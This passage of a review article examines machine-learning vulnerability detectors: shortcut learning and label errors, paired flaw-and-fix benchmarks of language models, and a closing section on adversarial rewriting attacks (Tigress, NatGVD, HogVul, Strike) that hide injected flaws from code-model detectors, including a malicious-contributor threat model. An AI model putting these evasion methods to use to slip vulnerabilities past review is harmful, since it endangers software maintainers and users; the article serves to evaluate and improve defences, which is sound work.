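Risse and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets of functions. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on word counts alone. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 score with that of the best published detector they found and with the score from flagging every function.

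| Dataset | Share vulnerable | F1 if everything is flagged | Word counts | Best published detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 9% | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 47.9% | 65% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10% | 11% | 48% |

The Devign result is less striking than the BigVul result, because flagging everything as vulnerable would score slightly higher than the classifier that uses word counts. Accuracy is more informative for Devign, since its two classes are nearly equal in size. Always answering "harmless" would be 52.1% accurate, while the word-count classifier reached 63.2% and the best detector reached 67.6%. The word-count classifier therefore achieved about 70% of the best detector's gain over always answering "harmless".

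On DiverseVul, a classifier that used only word counts did barely better than flagging every function. The best detector on that dataset must be using something the classifier couldn't extract from word counts, which could be the flaws themselves, telltale phrases or copied functions.

The experiment proves that a detector can score high on BigVul without any information about how the code works. LineVul and DeepDFA may not have reached their scores that way, because a detector that uses the code's structure could reach the same F1. Risse and colleagues admit this, though elsewhere in the paper they call shortcuts "the only plausible explanation" for the good scores.

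For BigVul, the label errors are better evidence that high-scoring detectors recognise something other than flaws. Even by the lowest estimate, 43% of its "vulnerable" labels are wrong. A perfect detector would flag only the correctly labelled 57%, giving it a precision of 100%, a recall of 57% and an F1 of about 73%. A detector with an F1 of 96% must therefore be reproducing many of the labelling mistakes, which it could not do by recognising flaws alone.

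Some word counts, however, are legitimate signs of a flaw rather than shortcuts. A call to `strcpy` is probably a real warning sign in any project, while a project's naming habits are useless outside it. The F1 of 86% doesn't show how much each kind of word contributes. Arp and colleagues similarly warn that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and they recommend deciding in advance what the detector should pick up.

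In *Shallow or Deep?*, Mazuera-Rozo, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues (2021) also found that a random forest, a simpler model, was competitive with a convolutional and a recurrent network on about 1.8 million C and C++ functions from three datasets. All the models were nearly perfect on the synthetic Juliet programs, so the researchers questioned whether Juliet is useful for judging detectors.

### Changing the code and watching the answer

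If a detector relies on a flaw, removing the flaw should change the detector's output. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) built a tool called VIPer to test this in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*. VIPer works on SARD's test programs, where comments mark the flaw and its repair. It finds ten features of vulnerable code by applying rules to a graph of the program. One rule looks for a call that writes $n$ bytes into a buffer that holds fewer than $n$.

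VIPer then makes small changes of two kinds. Suppose a program copies 20 characters into a 16-character array. Shrinking the array to 15 or copying 21 characters preserves the flaw, so the detector's answer should stay the same. Enlarging the array to 20 or copying only 16 characters removes the flaw, so the answer should change. The satisfaction rate is the share of changes after which the detector does what it should:

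$$SR = \frac{T'_{\text{preserve}} + T'_{\text{remove}}}{T_{\text{preserve}} + T_{\text{remove}}} \times 100$$

Here $T$ counts all changes of a kind and $T'$ those with the expected outcome.

Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD: SySeVR, LineVul, DeepDFA, DeepWukong (a graph network that works on slices) and ReVeal, the graph-based detector that Chakraborty's team published with a dataset of the same name. On average, the detectors changed their answers after only about 2% of the edits that preserved a flaw, but they also failed to change them after about 84% of the edits that removed one. LineVul never changed its answer after either kind of edit, and a program that labeled all code vulnerable would produce the same result.

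DeepWukong reacted to at most 48% of the removals for any type of overflow, but its combined satisfaction rate on overflows still averaged 88% because VIPer generated many more preserving changes than removing ones. The 2% figure is also weak evidence of understanding, because a detector that ignores array sizes won't react when an array shrinks by one byte.

Das and colleagues also made changes unrelated to the flaw, such as inserting an empty `printf("")` at the start of each function or an `if` whose condition can never be true. The impossible condition cut DeepWukong's recall by 29% and ReVeal's by 21%. They found a likely cause in the training data, where 326 SARD files repair a flaw by adding a condition such as `if(5!=5)`. A network trained on these files can learn to treat dead code as a sign of a repair. That can't be the whole cause, because ReVeal showed a consistent weakness on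 the real FFmpeg and QEMU functions in the Devign data.

Renaming identifiers cut LineVul's precision by 68%, but cut that of SySeVR, which replaces names with placeholders, by only 7%. Synthetic programs sometimes have names that reveal whether the code is vulnerable. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues mention a Juliet file whose name ends in `_bad.cpp`. If function names contain similar hints, LineVul could have learned to rely on them.

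The detectors held up in several of these tests:

- Changes in indentation cost LineVul and SySeVR less than 1% of their precision and recall.
- The empty print statement hardly affected DeepWukong's recall.
- Neither the print statement nor the impossible condition had a noticeable effect on DeepDFA, which only follows how values move between assignments.
- When VIPer removed a dangerous function that reads input, DeepWukong and SySeVR changed their answer every time. LineVul and ReVeal never did.

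DeepDFA's narrow focus also has a cost. It didn't react to any of the changes that corrected a wrongly calculated buffer size.

The 84% figure might be different for networks trained on real code instead of SARD. The measure also counts every unchanged answer after a flaw is removed as a failure, even if the detector had missed the flaw and its answer of "harmless" is now correct.

### What an explanation method can establish

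Explanation methods assign each token or line a relevance for one particular answer. Besides relevance propagation, a common choice is to multiply each input value $x_i$ by the rate at which the network's output $f$ changes with it:

$$r_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

LIME, another method, alters the code many times, records the network's answers and fits a simple linear model to them.

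In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods for highlighting the code behind a detector's answer on seven detectors, including VulDeePecker, SySeVR and Devign. They measured how well the highlighted code accounted for the detector's own answer (fidelity) and what share of the lines that trigger or fix the flaw was highlighted (coverage). For one graph network trained on SARD, fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but coverage of the triggering lines ranged from 7% to 64%.

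One would expect high fidelity and low coverage from a detector that uses shortcuts. But the explanation method could also be picking the wrong lines, and Cheng and colleagues blame both the detectors and the explanation method. They got a clearer result by repairing some of the flawed programs by hand. The detectors still flagged many of these repaired programs, but raised fewer false alarms on the repairs that came with the dataset. The networks seem to have learned what that dataset's repairs look like.

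*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) warns that explanations based on raw attention weights, which LineVul uses to rank lines, are often unreliable. The paper therefore also uses more advanced explanation methods when it compares the relevance of lines with the location of the flaw.

Explanations may be most useful for uncovering shortcuts that nobody suspected, as with the Google Play address. They are much worse at showing that a detector works for the right reason. For example, the flaw in `save_name` is a missing length check, and a method that distributes relevance among the tokens present cannot highlight missing code.

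Deleting code gives firmer evidence than a relevance score. *Coca* (2024) describes P2IM, a method that cuts a program down to the smallest snippet the detector still flags. If only `char name[16];` were left of `save_name`, the detector could not be reacting to the overflow, since nothing writes to the array. If the `strcpy` line were left as well, the detector might be detecting the overflow, or it might flag every `strcpy`. To tell which, a researcher has to test it on a function in which the same `strcpy` is harmless, such as the repaired `save_name`.

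## Tests that pair a flaw with its fix

In a paired test, a detector gets a function from before and after a repair, one version at a time, and must flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one. The two versions share most of their text, so a detector that relies on shortcuts will usually give both the same answer and fail. Both trained detectors and language models do much worse on these tests than their F1 scores suggest. The score for guessing depends on how one guesses, so claims that a detector does "no better than chance" need care.

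### Four outcomes, and what a guesser would score

A model tested on both versions of `save_name` can produce four results. The last column shows how often each would occur if the model ignored the code and flagged every function with the same probability $p$.

| Outcome | Flawed version | Repaired version | Share for a guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flag | Clear | $p(1-p)$ |
| Both flagged | Flag | Flag | $p^2$ |
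| Both cleared | Clear | Clear | $(1-p)^2$ |
| Reversed | Clear | Flag | $(1-p)p$ |

With the earlier example scores of 0.62 and 0.58, the threshold determines which of the first three outcomes occurs. A reversed pair can occur only if the repaired version scores higher than the flawed one.

The share of correct pairs is called pair-correct. For a guesser it equals the share of reversed pairs, so the difference between them, the net score, is zero for every $p$:

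$$\text{net score} = p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$$

The pair-correct score can mislead on its own. Tossing a coin for each function scores 25% and flagging every function scores 0%, though neither method looks at the code. A model that notices some repairs but gives both functions the same answer in most pairs can also score below 25%. The net score is zero for both guessing methods and higher for that model.

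The net score also equals the detector's recall minus its false-positive rate on the repaired functions, because pairs in which it flags both versions cancel out. Accuracy on a set of pairs is 50% plus half the net score.

F1 behaves quite differently. Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so a guesser has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of $p$, which gives

$$F1 = \frac{2p}{1+2p}$$

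This rises with every extra flag, from 50% for the coin to 67% for flagging everything.

### Results up to 2024

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) built a dataset of 26,200 functions, VulnPatchPairs, that pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. The vulnerable functions came from the Devign dataset, which lacks the repaired versions, so they retrieved those from the FFmpeg and QEMU repositories. They trained six code language models on Devign in the usual way, five of them from its public leaderboard, and tested them on the pairs.

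The six detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test and 43.4% on the pairs, which is worse than guessing. Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors can't distinguish a flaw from its fix. Such a detector would score about 50% on the pairs, which fits VulBERTa, PLBart and CoTexT (50% to 53%) but not CodeBERT (29.4%). CodeBERT did react to the repairs, but it labelled only the repaired version as flawed more often than only the flawed version, by 41 percentage points. One possible reason is that repairs usually add code, and CodeBERT may have learned to associate long functions with flaws.

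The dataset's labels are also unreliable. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labeled vulnerable in the source data and judged 68 of the labels correct. Ding and colleagues later applied a stricter rule to 50 of the dataset's vulnerable functions and judged only 36% of the labels correct.

A wrong label is especially damaging in a paired test. If the "vulnerable" version is actually harmless, the repaired one usually is too, so a perfect detector would mark both as safe and fail the pair. If 36% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would score 36% on pair-correct and 68% on accuracy. Such errors pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so they can't explain CodeBERT's result.

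PrimeVul has much better labels. Ding and colleagues formed 5,480 pairs from it, keeping only those whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, and set aside 564 pairs for testing. They fine-tuned the smaller models on PrimeVul but only prompted GPT-4, either giving it two worked examples or asking it to reason step by step.

| | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
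|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.30% | 8.16% | 88.30% | 1.24% | +1.1 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% | +3.4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% | +4.6 |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% | −2.0 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, and on the pair-correct score it did worse. GPT-4 looks slightly better on the net score. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 73 pairs right and 47 the wrong way round, a gap that guessing would seldom produce. It apparently noticed a few repairs, though far too few to be useful. StarCoder2's 13 correct and seven reversed pairs could easily be due to chance.

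The paired format doesn't protect against leaks between training and test data. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2 on BigVul, it got 35.23% of the pairs right and reversed only 2.18%. The same model did much worse on PrimeVul, probably in part because PrimeVul's split by date prevents most such leaks, while BigVul's random split allows them.

### Sixty-eight models under one protocol

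These results are from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The largest newer comparison is a September 2026 preprint by Cichoń and Dmitruk, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They tested seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, by sending them text through an API, and also ran 61 downloadable open models with 1.5 billion to 36 billion parameters.

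Cichoń and Dmitruk tested the API models on five existing sets of pairs, including PrimeVul's and VulnPatchPairs, and on a new one. The new set pools 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions, and they drew 1,000 of these for the main comparison. For half of the 1,000, someone had reproduced the flaw by running the code. They tested the open models only on these 1,000 pairs. Every model had to begin its answer with a verdict line in a fixed format. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

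Across the 42 combinations of API model and benchmark, pair-correct ranged from 6% to 25% and F1 on the same answers from 36% to 68%. The table gives the results on the 1,000 pairs, with two guessers for comparison.

| | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | +21.7 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | +15.8 | 62.8% |
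| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | +12.6 | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | +9.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | +9.2 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | +6.8 | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | +2.6 | 60.8% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 66.7% |
| Coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50.0% |

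Ranking models by F1 on a test that pairs flaws with fixes mostly ranks them by how readily they flag code. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table, but it flagged 93% of the flawed functions and 84% of the repaired ones. Its F1 is only half a point above what flagging every function would score. Across the 42 combinations, the rank correlation between F1 and the share of pairs in which both functions were flagged was +0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between F1 and pair-correct was only +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.46.

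This holds for tests with equal numbers of flawed and harmless functions. On PrimeVul's full test set, where flagging every function gives an F1 of only about 5%, a model would gain nothing by flagging too many.

Pair-correct doesn't penalize a model for reversing pairs. It ranks Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, above Claude Opus 4.8, even though Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of the pairs and Opus only 1.9%. Opus has the higher net score on this benchmark, but on JitVul, another of the five existing sets, Qwen3-8B had a net score of 17 points and Opus 8.

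All seven API models had a net score above zero on the 1,000 pairs. For 37 of the 61 open models, the 95% interval included zero, so their verdicts did not clearly distinguish flawed code from repaired code. Some of these 37 flagged nearly everything, and one flagged only 3%. Seven models tuned for security work did no better than the rest, with net scores between about −3 and +5 points. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored +20.5, roughly matching Grok 4.3, so size mattered less than one might expect.

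However, 64 of the 68 models gave the flawed and repaired versions of a function the same answer more often than independent guesses would. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 63% of all functions. A guesser that flagged functions at random at that rate would give both versions the same answer in 53% of pairs, but Opus did so in 80%. These models' verdicts do depend on the code, but largely on the part that the repair leaves unchanged. A long function full of pointer arithmetic may look dangerous both before and after someone adds the missing check.

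Cichoń and Dmitruk go further and write that the shared text determines the verdicts. That claim is too strong for the better models. Opus changed its answer in 196 of the 1,000 pairs, and 177 of those changes were in the right direction.

They also checked whether the method of reading verdicts or the limit on answer length had lowered the scores. Some evaluations, including this one, read the verdict from a fixed line, while others have a second language model read the whole answer and decide what it concluded. Switching to the second method changed pair-correct by 0.1 points for the median model, but by up to 17 points for models whose explanation contradicted their verdict line. With PrimeVul's limit of 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its attempts. Raising the limit to 32,768 solved this, but on 90 pairs it added only about two points to pair-correct, within the margin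 of error.

### What a probe finds inside the models

A model might register a repair internally and still give the wrong verdict. To look for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk used a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a function $x$ into one vector $\bar h(x)$, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to labelled functions:

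$$s(x) = w \cdot \bar h(x) + b$$

Every test of the probe used projects it had not trained on. A pair counted as correct if the probe scored the flawed version higher than the repaired one. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

On six open models, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts, converted to the same scale, reached 50% to 57%. The conversion puts the verdicts at a slight disadvantage, because a yes-or-no answer ties on most pairs and each tie counts as half. But Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked the models whether the function had a flaw and measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no". This score rarely ties, and it reached only 45% to 55%.

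Most of the probe's success could come from length. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable would beat the probe. In the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%, the probe ranked a median of 78% correctly across 67 models, while a similar classifier that used only word frequencies ranked 64% correctly. The activations therefore contain information about which version is repaired, beyond length and word frequencies, that the verdicts don't reflect.

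This information may not be about flaws. The probe's accuracy fell to 55%, close to guessing, on 125 pairs in which the repair had shortened the function. The probe seems to detect the kind of code that repairs add, such as the length check in `save_name`. A probe that had learned only to associate an early `return` after a comparison with repaired functions would rank `save_name` correctly, but it would give the same ranking if the added line checked something irrelevant. The probe's accuracy on all pairs also ranged only from 76% to 83% across models, although the models' verdicts differed widely. This suggests that the probe measures patterns in how programmers repair code more than any model's understanding of the code.

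The result also does not show that the models use this information. Any network that can continue or describe the repaired `save_name` must represent the added line somehow. The probe is a separate classifier that learned from the labels which parts of the activations to combine, and the model may never combine them that way when it writes its verdict. Testing this would require shifting the activations along the direction $w$ and checking whether the verdict changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do. They also did not include a probe on an untrained network, which would show how much of the ranking comes from the text alone.

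### Reasons to doubt the low scores

Many pairs may have no right answer, which is the most serious objection to these tests. Ding and colleagues concede that judging a function without its context may be "an impossible question", and the audit by Risse, Liu and Böhme supports them. For example, both versions of the array-splitting function are safe if its callers never pass a zero, so a model could reasonably label both safe, but this counts as a failure. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on their pairs, so nobody knows what a good score would be. They recommend choosing pairs that a reader can judge from the function alone.

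The objection limits what pair-correct can show about a model's ability. It doesn't justify relying on F1 instead, because skill can't produce a high F1 on undecidable pairs either.

The repaired version may also contain a second flaw that nobody has reported. A strong model that finds it would be marked wrong on that pair. Scoring the explanation as well as the verdict should reduce this problem, and it does separate the models more. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite OpenVul, a benchmark on which a judge model also assesses the reasoning. There DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% of the pairs right, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 7.5%. Cichoń and Dmitruk's own finding that small models do about as well as large ones may therefore depend partly on scoring only the verdict.

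Wrong labels seem to affect scores less than one would expect. The seven API models averaged a pair-correct score of about 12% on both VulnPatchPairs, where 36% of labels are accurate, and PrimeVul, where around 90% are. If labels were the main obstacle, the models should have scored clearly higher on PrimeVul. Their training text may also have included the public benchmarks, but that would more likely raise their scores than lower them.

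The study has not been peer reviewed, and both authors work at a company, Striga. It gives the score of the rule that picks the shorter function as 91% in one place and 87.5% in another. It also used only one prompt, and different wording might have changed the results. But it lists all four outcomes for every model on the 1,000 pairs, so readers can recompute the net scores, and other teams have found the same gap. In the original JitVul experiments, for example, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% but got 1% of the pairs right.

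The study doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which did the auditing for *VulValidate*, and paired scores for models released since July 2026 don't seem to have appeared yet. More elaborate systems can do better than a single model examining a single function. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a pipeline of several cooperating agents that first works out how the code should behave, and it reportedly gets 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right.

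### Detectors trained on the pairs themselves

Training did not require most of the detectors above to compare a flaw with its fix. *PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) adds this comparison to CodeBERT's training. The network turns each function into a vector, and the training penalises it when a flawed function and a harmless one get similar vectors. The penalty is larger if the harmless function is the repaired version of the flawed one. The training data came from 4,314 Linux kernel pairs.

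PatchCon got 32.6% of its test pairs right, compared with 20.6% for the best rival that Lu and colleagues reran. Guessing independently on each half of a pair would get at most 25% right on average, however often the guesser flagged code, so the network has probably learned something about the repairs. It also beat the rerun rivals on kernel flaws published after the training data ended, so memorised copies are unlikely to explain its results. However, these results all come from one project, whose programmers may repair similar mistakes in similar ways.

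In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) report a far higher pair-correct of 93.66% on PrimeVul, with no reversed pairs and none in which the model flagged both versions. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to score a function piece by piece, using the pieces that differ between the flawed and fixed versions as examples of flawed code.

There are reasons for caution about Yu and colleagues' results. They list 854 test pairs, while PrimeVul's published test set has 564, so they can't have used the same test. Their comparison table also combines numbers from two different CodeBERT experiments in one row. Their model's accuracy was 96.83% on PrimeVul but 72% on SVEN, a small dataset with hand-checked labels. That is still well above guessing, but a detector that had learned to recognise repairs in general should not lose so much accuracy on cleaner data. Overlap between the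 training and test functions could explain the drop, and repeating the experiment on PrimeVul's published split would help to test that.

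## Attacks that rewrite code to mislead a detector

An attacker can often hide a flaw from a trained detector by rewriting the code without changing what it does. Published success rates for attacks on flaws that the detector had already found range from 2% to 99%. They depend mostly on the detector, how much information the attacker can get from it, and how strange the new code is allowed to look. The targets were trained classifiers with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, not large language models or agents.

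### What the attacker controls and sees

*NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who proposes a change to a public project on GitHub. The change contains a flaw that the attacker hopes to exploit later, and the project's maintainers check new code with automatic tools, including a detector. An employee who slips a flaw into a company's private code is in much the same position. Both attackers control the code they submit but can't alter the detector or its training data.

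Some attackers can see the detector's exact score for any code they submit, while others see only the verdict or nothing at all. The number of attempts also matters, because a maintainer would notice a contributor who submitted the same function 500 times in slightly different forms. But many detectors are public, so an attacker can run a copy privately, try as many times as they like, and see the scores. The copy helps only to the extent that it resembles the detector the project uses, including its training and threshold.

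Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, define the attack in terms of the threshold. Let $\Pr(D,q)$ be the score that detector $D$ gives to a flawed program $q$, and let $\delta$ be the threshold. The attacker looks for a rewritten program $q^+$ with

$$\Pr(D,q) > \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr(D,q^+) \le \delta$$

If $T(q)$ contains every program that the attacker can make from $q$ with semantics-preserving transformations, this becomes a search for the lowest score:

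$$q^+ = \arg\min_{q' \in T(q)} \Pr(D,q')$$

An attacker who wants to smuggle in a flaw only needs to lower the code's score to the threshold or below. In the earlier example, the flawed `save_name` scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.6, so a drop of 0.02 would be enough. An attacker could also raise the score of harmless code above the threshold to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

### How this differs from attacks on images

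An attacker can also fool a neural network that classifies images by changing every pixel so slightly that the picture looks the same to a person. Code can't be changed this way because it consists of separate symbols, and no token is only slightly different from `strcpy`. One wrong character can stop the program from compiling. The rewritten program must also behave as before and keep its flaw. Li and colleagues note that the requirement to keep the flaw has no counterpart in other fields.

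Rewriting code can remove a flaw without changing how the code handles ordinary inputs. Suppose a rewriting tool enlarged the array in `save_name` from 16 to 64 characters. The function would treat ordinary names as before and pass any test that used only those, but a name of 40 characters would no longer overflow the array. A detector that reported no flaw in this version would be right, at least for names of that length. An attack experiment that doesn't check for such cases can count the detector's correct answers as successful attacks.

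Attackers also have more freedom with code than with images, because the change need not be small. Li and colleagues accept any amount of rewriting. They exclude only obfuscation, which makes code deliberately hard to understand, because users distrust obfuscated code from strangers. Rath and colleagues are stricter and allow only code that an average developer could plausibly have written.

### Rewriting without looking at the detector

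Li and colleagues tested four detectors on rewritten code before proposing a defence called ZigZag. Four members of the team had also designed one of the detectors, SySeVR. They collected 6,803 programs, some from real C software with flaws listed in the NVD and some from SARD, and used 80% of them for training. They then used a tool called Tigress to apply each of eight transformations to the programs. One transformation splits a function in two. When Tigress split a function with an integer overflow, it also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaced arrays with pointers.

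Tigress rewrote the programs without access to the detectors' output, and nobody picked the transformation that worked best on each program. The table shows the average over the eight transformations. Where Li and colleagues don't report this average, it is calculated from their results for the individual transformations.

| Detector | Flaws missed, original code | Flaws missed, rewritten code | False-positive rate, original code | False-positive rate, rewritten code |
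|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR (slices) | 9.9% | 74.8% | 7.0% | 21.8% |
| Convolutional network (functions) | 18.8% | 55.9% | 10.5% | 46.0% |
| LSTM (functions) | 12.0% | 52.9% | 7.3% | 43.3% |
| LSTM with syntax trees (functions) | 12.4% | 52.3% | 7.3% | 42.0% |

In this experiment's best-known result, SySeVR's false-negative rate rose from 9.9% to 68.1%. The 68.1% includes the unaltered test programs, so it understates the effect of the rewriting.

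On rewritten code, none of the four detectors could usefully distinguish vulnerable samples from harmless ones. SySeVR flagged about 25% of the vulnerable samples and 22% of the harmless ones, while the other three flagged 44% to 48% of the vulnerable functions and 42% to 46% of the harmless ones. SySeVR seems to be the least robust, and Li and colleagues suspect that a slice is more sensitive than a whole function to changes in the vulnerable code. But the false alarm rates suggest that SySeVR missed more flaws mainly because it flagged fewer samples of both kinds. The detectors probably failed because the rewritten programs looked unlike anything in the training data. That failure helps an attacker, but the rewriting doesn't hide flaws in particular.

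To check that the flaws had survived, the team marked every vulnerable line and traced it into the rewritten program. Experts also examined 200 randomly chosen vulnerable programs by hand, which took about 105 hours, and confirmed that the flaws were still there. If those 200 are representative, it is unlikely that more than about 1.5% of the rewritten programs had lost their flaw, far too few to explain the results. However, the team doesn't report triggering the flaws.

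The team also rewrote versions of FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL that contained flaws reported between 2017 and 2019, and tested them with detectors trained on older flaws. The rewriting hid 19 flaws from SySeVR and 8 to 12 from each of the other detectors. SySeVR's count was higher because it had detected more of the flaws before the rewriting.

A human reviewer would probably have rejected most of this code. One of the new functions in the integer-overflow example is named `_1_ff_j2k_dwt_init_ff_j2k_dwt_init_split_1`, which no programmer would choose. The experiment is good evidence that these detectors depend on code looking the way it usually does, but weaker evidence that an attacker could get a flaw into a project whose maintainers read contributions.

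### Changes that a reviewer might accept

NatGVD, the attack by Rath and colleagues, makes only changes that look like ordinary programming. It can turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, negate a condition and swap its branches, or split a long calculation into steps. It leaves names alone, and it adds no unused code because analysis tools can find such code.

The attacker in this study sees only the verdict, so a change that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 looks the same as one that achieves nothing. NatGVD therefore doesn't search step by step. It generates many versions of a function, and the attack succeeds if the detector clears one of them. This way of counting makes the number of versions important. If each version had a 5% chance of passing and the chances were independent, 20 versions would succeed with a probability of

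$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Real versions of one function resemble each other and tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller.

| Detector | Dataset | Flaws hidden by one change | Flaws hidden using all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Devign | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Devign | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | BigVul | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | BigVul | 1.8% | 2.1% |

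ReGVD is a graph network that takes its starting values from a code language model. NatGVD hid at most 53% of the flaws, even with many attempts per function, whereas the average Tigress transformation made every detector miss more than half in a single attempt. The comparison is rough because the detectors and data differ, but requiring the code to look natural probably makes the attack much less effective.

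Rath and colleagues conclude that detectors without graphs may be more robust, because their attack, NatGVD, hardly affected LineVul. This is partly because NatGVD makes changes that alter a program's graph, which LineVul doesn't use. NatGVD never renames identifiers, and when Das and colleagues did so, LineVul's precision fell by 68%. LineVul and UniXcoder were also trained on a different dataset from the three detectors that did worst.

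The percentages may overstate how many flaws an attacker could hide, because they apparently cover only functions that have a suitable place for a change. Only 31% to 63% of the correctly flagged functions do. LineVul's rate falls slightly, from 2.10% to 2.07%, when NatGVD adds more versions to those it has already tried, which couldn't happen if the rate always covered the same functions. If the percentages do leave out unsuitable functions, NatGVD could hide at most about a third of all the flaws that ReVeal had found. Attackers who write the flawed function themselves are less limited, because they can include a suitable loop or condition.

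Generating the versions is quick. For UniXcoder, it took just over six minutes to generate about 28,800 versions of 178 functions, or about 160 per function. Collecting 160 verdicts from a project's maintainers would be harder. An attacker who can collect that many probably has a copy of the detector, and could then read its scores too.

Rath and colleagues checked that every rewritten version of the Devign functions compiles, and two of the researchers compared 100 versions with the originals and found them equivalent. They didn't run the code to test whether the flaws survived. Ten programmers agreed that the changes look natural, but they judged short examples of each kind of change rather than whole functions. On average the rewriting doubled the number of lines, so a reviewer might well ask why a simple function had become so long.

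### Search guided by the score

An attacker who sees the detector's score can lower it one change at a time. If renaming a variable in `save_name` lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.61, the attacker keeps the new name. If rewriting the call to `store` then raises the score, the attacker undoes that change. This simple search can get stuck when no single change lowers the score but two changes together would. Two attacks from 2026 try to avoid this by combining new names with changes to the code's structure.

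*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which each candidate moves towards both the best version it has found and the best version any candidate has found. It switches between renaming and restructuring when one stops helping. HogVul attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, three code language models trained as detectors on Devign, DiverseVul and BigVul. Its success rates ranged from 75% for CodeBERT on BigVul to 97% for CodeT5 on Devign. An older attack that only renames variables reached 45% to 82%, and one that only inserts unused code reached 49% to 75%.

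HogVul did better than both in all nine combinations, so combining the two kinds of change seems to help. Its lead over newer attacks is less clear. Yang and colleagues write that HogVul outperformed all of them on Devign, but they report 91.5% for an attack called SLODA and 87.8% for HogVul against CodeBERT.

HogVul keeps 20 candidates and runs for up to 20 rounds, so a full search should need roughly 400 scores or more. Yang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that preserves the program's behaviour, but none of their five measures tests whether the flaw is still there. CodeBLEU, one of the five, compares the text and structure of the original and rewritten code, and its score would hardly change if the rewrite enlarged an array from 16 to 64 characters.

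In September 2026, Duan, Lin and colleagues presented the Strike attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. Strike uses a language model to suggest structural changes that fit the surrounding code, keeps the combinations that lower the detector's confidence in the right answer, and then repeats the process with names. Duan and colleagues report that the detectors were trained on functions from Juliet. The attack started only from functions the detector had classified correctly.

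| Detector | Accuracy before the attack | Vulnerable functions cleared after the attack | Harmless functions flagged after the attack | Average queries per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.76% | 99.23% | 98.50% | 1,505 |
| CodeGPT | 65.23% | 99.15% | 98.45% | 1,409 |
| CodeT5 | 63.62% | 98.54% | 97.25% | 698 |

Strike also succeeded in 99.96% of cases against the somewhat newer Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. When a different language model suggested the changes, the average number of queries for CodeGPT fell to 332, but the success rate also fell, from 98.8% to 91.5%.

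Names mattered most. When the team removed the renaming stage, the success rate against CodeBERT fell from 77% to 29%, whereas removing all structural changes reduced it only to 63%. (These figures are averages over vulnerability detection and two other tasks.)

Duan and colleagues have the best evidence that the flaws survived the rewriting. They put each rewritten function back into its complete test program, compiled the program and ran it with tools that report memory errors and similar faults. A vulnerable function passed only if it caused the same category of failure as the original. About 88% of the cases gave a clear result, and over 98% of those behaved as before. When the team counted only attacks that passed this check, the success rates on the cases with clear results were still 96% to 98%.

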